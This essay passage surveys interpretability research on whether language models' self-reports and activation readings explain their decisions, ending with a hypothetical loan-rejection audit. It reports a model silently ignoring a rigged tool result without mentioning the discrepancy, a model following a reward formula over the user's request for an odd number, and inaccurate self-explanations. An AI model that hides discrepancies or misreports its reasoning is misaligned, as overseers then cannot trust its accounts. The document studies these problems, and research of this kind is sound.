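Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to make an oracle more reliable. On the secret-word test, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the items had an accepted answer. A system that used this rule would answer "unknown" for the rest.

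Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders learn without questions or known answers. One model describes an activation in fewer than 500 tokens, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the second succeeds. Success is measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilt activation is no closer to the original than the average activation, and 1 if it is exact. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

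In the 80-layer example, one layer's activations at one position take up 131,072 bits, about 15 times as many as 500 tokens can carry. If a 500-token description can recover most of the variation in those activations, the stored bits must be highly redundant. But the description could still miss the part that determined a decision.

In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer. Independent tracing of the model's features supported this explanation.

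The researchers also used descriptions to change what the model did. In the odd-or-even test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They took the description of an activation that represented the reward, replaced "reward" with "penalty", converted the old and new descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that affected its choice.

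Many other statements in the descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean history, for example, a description might name a source that the text does not mention. Claims were right more often when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which they could check. Claims about what the model was thinking may be less reliable.

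The method also requires a lot of computation. Training a pair for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Because each activation needs its own description, applying the method to every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Finding a concept is not finding a cause

People who ask why a model did something want to know what caused it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether activation readers help find the cause. They collected surprising responses from ordinary conversations and had an AI agent investigate each one by editing the prompt and running the model again. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, apparently because of the names of the code's two inputs. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were called "max" and "min",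 but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

The researchers then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the response. Some versions could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a list of active features. The predictor was no more accurate with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions.

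The readings nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected the two only 0.6 per cent of the time. Activation readers may do better at finding a secret word because the word is out of place in the conversation. In an ordinary decision, the cause is one of many relevant things that the model represents, so finding it in the activations does not show that it affected the decision.

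Tools that read a model's activations also complicate the idea that the model has privileged access to its own states. If outsiders can record the activations, the model no longer has information that they lack. It could still have an advantage if it interpreted its own states better than outsiders do, and experiments with trained self-reports test for this.

### Training a model to report on itself

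*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training improves a model's reports of the preferences it has learned to use when choosing for invented characters. Before this training, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then trained both models on correct reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, respectively. Training also improved reports about preferences the models already had before the experiment, so the models had learned more than a list of answers.

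In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained to predict its own behavior with a different model trained to predict that same behavior. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints, removed the hints and recorded whether and how its answers changed. They then trained a copy of Qwen and a Llama model of similar size to predict these changes. In a second task, the models predicted the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations.

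| Predictor of Qwen's behaviour | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 83% | 64% |
| Trained Llama | 58% | 54% |
| Untrained Qwen | 9% | 5% |

The figures are the percentages of predictions that were entirely correct. Li and colleagues take the difference between the trained models as evidence of privileged access. But Qwen could succeed at the first task by working out how it would answer without the hint, which could also explain Binder's result. In a third task, describing the features of Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 itself. The advantage there seems to come from having similar activations, which a closely related model can also have.

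Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in 2026. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model to predict how edits would change their own responses in ordinary conversations, and trained each to make the same predictions about the other. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. But training to predict the effects of edits made two Qwen models much better at judging their own responses, even on kinds of prompts that were not used in training. Training can therefore make self-reports more accurate by teaching a model how models like it behave, without giving it any special access.

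### The dispute over trained self-reports

Ethan Perez and Robert Long argued in 2023 that training could make a model's reports about itself informative. They proposed training models on many questions about themselves whose answers researchers can verify, while limiting any incentive to answer the unverifiable questions in a particular way. If the models learned to consult their own states, they might also answer new questions correctly, perhaps even about whether they have experiences. Researchers would check whether the answers stayed consistent across contexts and agreed with evidence from inside the network.

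One reason to train models on checked answers about themselves is that there is little reason to expect their untrained reports to be accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrongly said that it carried the 1 when adding. The training at least rewards a model for being right about itself. Plunkett and colleagues found that it also improved reports about new characters and older preferences, which is the kind of generalisation Perez and Long hoped for.

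Critics worry that a model may learn what a good self-report sounds like. Philosophers call this the gaming problem, as Zakharova explains in *Missing the Subject*. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can produce the signs of an inner state without having the state. Questions with checkable answers help only if the model cannot answer them without introspection, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study showing that standard tests of activation readers can be passed without access to the activations.

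Karvonen and colleagues' 2026 experiments had mixed results. Training on yes-or-no predictions generalised well. Models were also trained to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, which helped weaker models predict what the model would do after an edit but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong predictor can already guess a good deal from the conversation, so believing a false detail harms its predictions more. The explanations used for training came from real experiments, but many were probably partly wrong, and the models could learn their style more easily than they could learn to be accurate.

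Zakharova also argues that even reliable reports would not be introspection. On her view, a language model is not a lasting subject that could have states and later know them as its own. She adds that someone who introspects cannot be mistaken about whose state it is, whereas a model that infers something about itself from text could infer the same thing about another model. A lender can address the practical problem by recording which version of the model made each decision, but this would not satisfy Zakharova, since anybody could use the record to make the same judgement.

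The two sides disagree most about questions that nobody can check. A model that does well on checkable questions may or may not do well on the rest, and Perez and Long's most ambitious use for self-reports, finding out whether a model has experiences, depends on questions nobody can check. The case for training is stronger when researchers can test each new report, as they usually can for a loan decision. Such a report is useful mainly because it can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to test. Li and colleagues themselves say that when the stakes are high, people must always check such reports by more rigorous methods.

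### "Why did you reject this loan?"

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model reads the file and ends with "approve" or "reject", and the lender rejects the application if the probability of "reject" is above 0.5. One applicant has missed two card payments and has a freelance income that varies from month to month. The model gives "reject" a probability of 0.81, and the applicant asks why.

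The lender's software starts from the log, which contains the file, the model version, its settings and the probability. It then collects possible reasons from the model's own explanation, its chain of thought and an activation reader. The software doesn't count any of these as a cause until it has edited the file and rerun the same version of the model. The figures here are invented.

| Change to the file | Probability of rejection |
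|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Remove the missed payments | 0.72 |
| Make the income steady, with the same average | 0.69 |
| Make both of these changes | 0.31 |
| Replace the postcode with one from a richer area | 0.80 |

If the software tested one change at a time, it might rule out both the missed payments and the varying income as causes, since the model still rejects the application when only one is corrected. The model approves the application only when both are corrected, because each problem is enough for a rejection by itself.

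The edited file must also be believable. If the applicant's letter apologises for the missed payments, the software has to remove the apology as well, or the model's input will still contain evidence of them.

Every statement in the full report carries a mark for the kind of evidence behind it.

| Statement | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a rejection probability of 0.81, and the limit was 0.5 | Logged | Record of the decision |
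| The model represented the applicant's area as one where many people fail to repay | Read from activations | Nine of ten readings agreed |
| The missed payments and the varying income were each enough for a rejection | Inferred | Results for the edited files |
| The postcode had little or no effect by itself | Inferred | Results for the edited files |
| Whether other clues to the area, such as the employer's address, affected the decision | Unknown | Not tested |
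| How the network combined the facts into a probability | Unknown | No trace of the calculation |

The second statement shows why the marks matter. Changing the postcode hardly affected the result, so the lender should not give the postcode as the reason for the rejection. An investigator who saw only the reading might conclude that the model rejected the applicant because of where she lives. The model did represent the area, though, so the lender has good grounds to test the other clues to it before ruling out an effect.

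The applicant needs a shorter answer: "You missed two payments and your income varies. Either one alone would have led us to reject your application. We have not yet ruled out that where you live affected the decision, and we do not know how the system combined the facts."

Before using the system, the lender has to test whether its reports are trustworthy in general. One way is to plant a cause that nobody would guess. Engineers could train a copy of the model on examples in which applications submitted on a Tuesday do worse, without stating the rule, much as Plunkett and colleagues trained models on random preferences. If the copy's reports attribute rejections caused by the day to income and missed payments, the reports are based on common sense.

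Another test changes the model's state but not the file. Engineers could alter the activations to represent a steady income, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned a reward into a penalty. Suppose this removes the effect of the varying income on the decision. If the model still gives the varying income as its reason, its explanation comes from the file and not from the state that produced the decision, so it fails Lindsey's grounding requirement.

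The outside observer is a second model trained on the same past decisions and test results. It is given the file and the decision, and predicts how 200 new edits would affect the decision, first without the report and then with it. The report must not include the results of those edits. If the observer gets 150 right without the report and 170 with it, the report added information. If it gets only 151 right with the report, the lender has no evidence that the activation reader or the model's own explanation is worth its cost. The lender should repeat the comparison with a weaker and a stronger observer, because Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations helped one kind of observer and misled the other.
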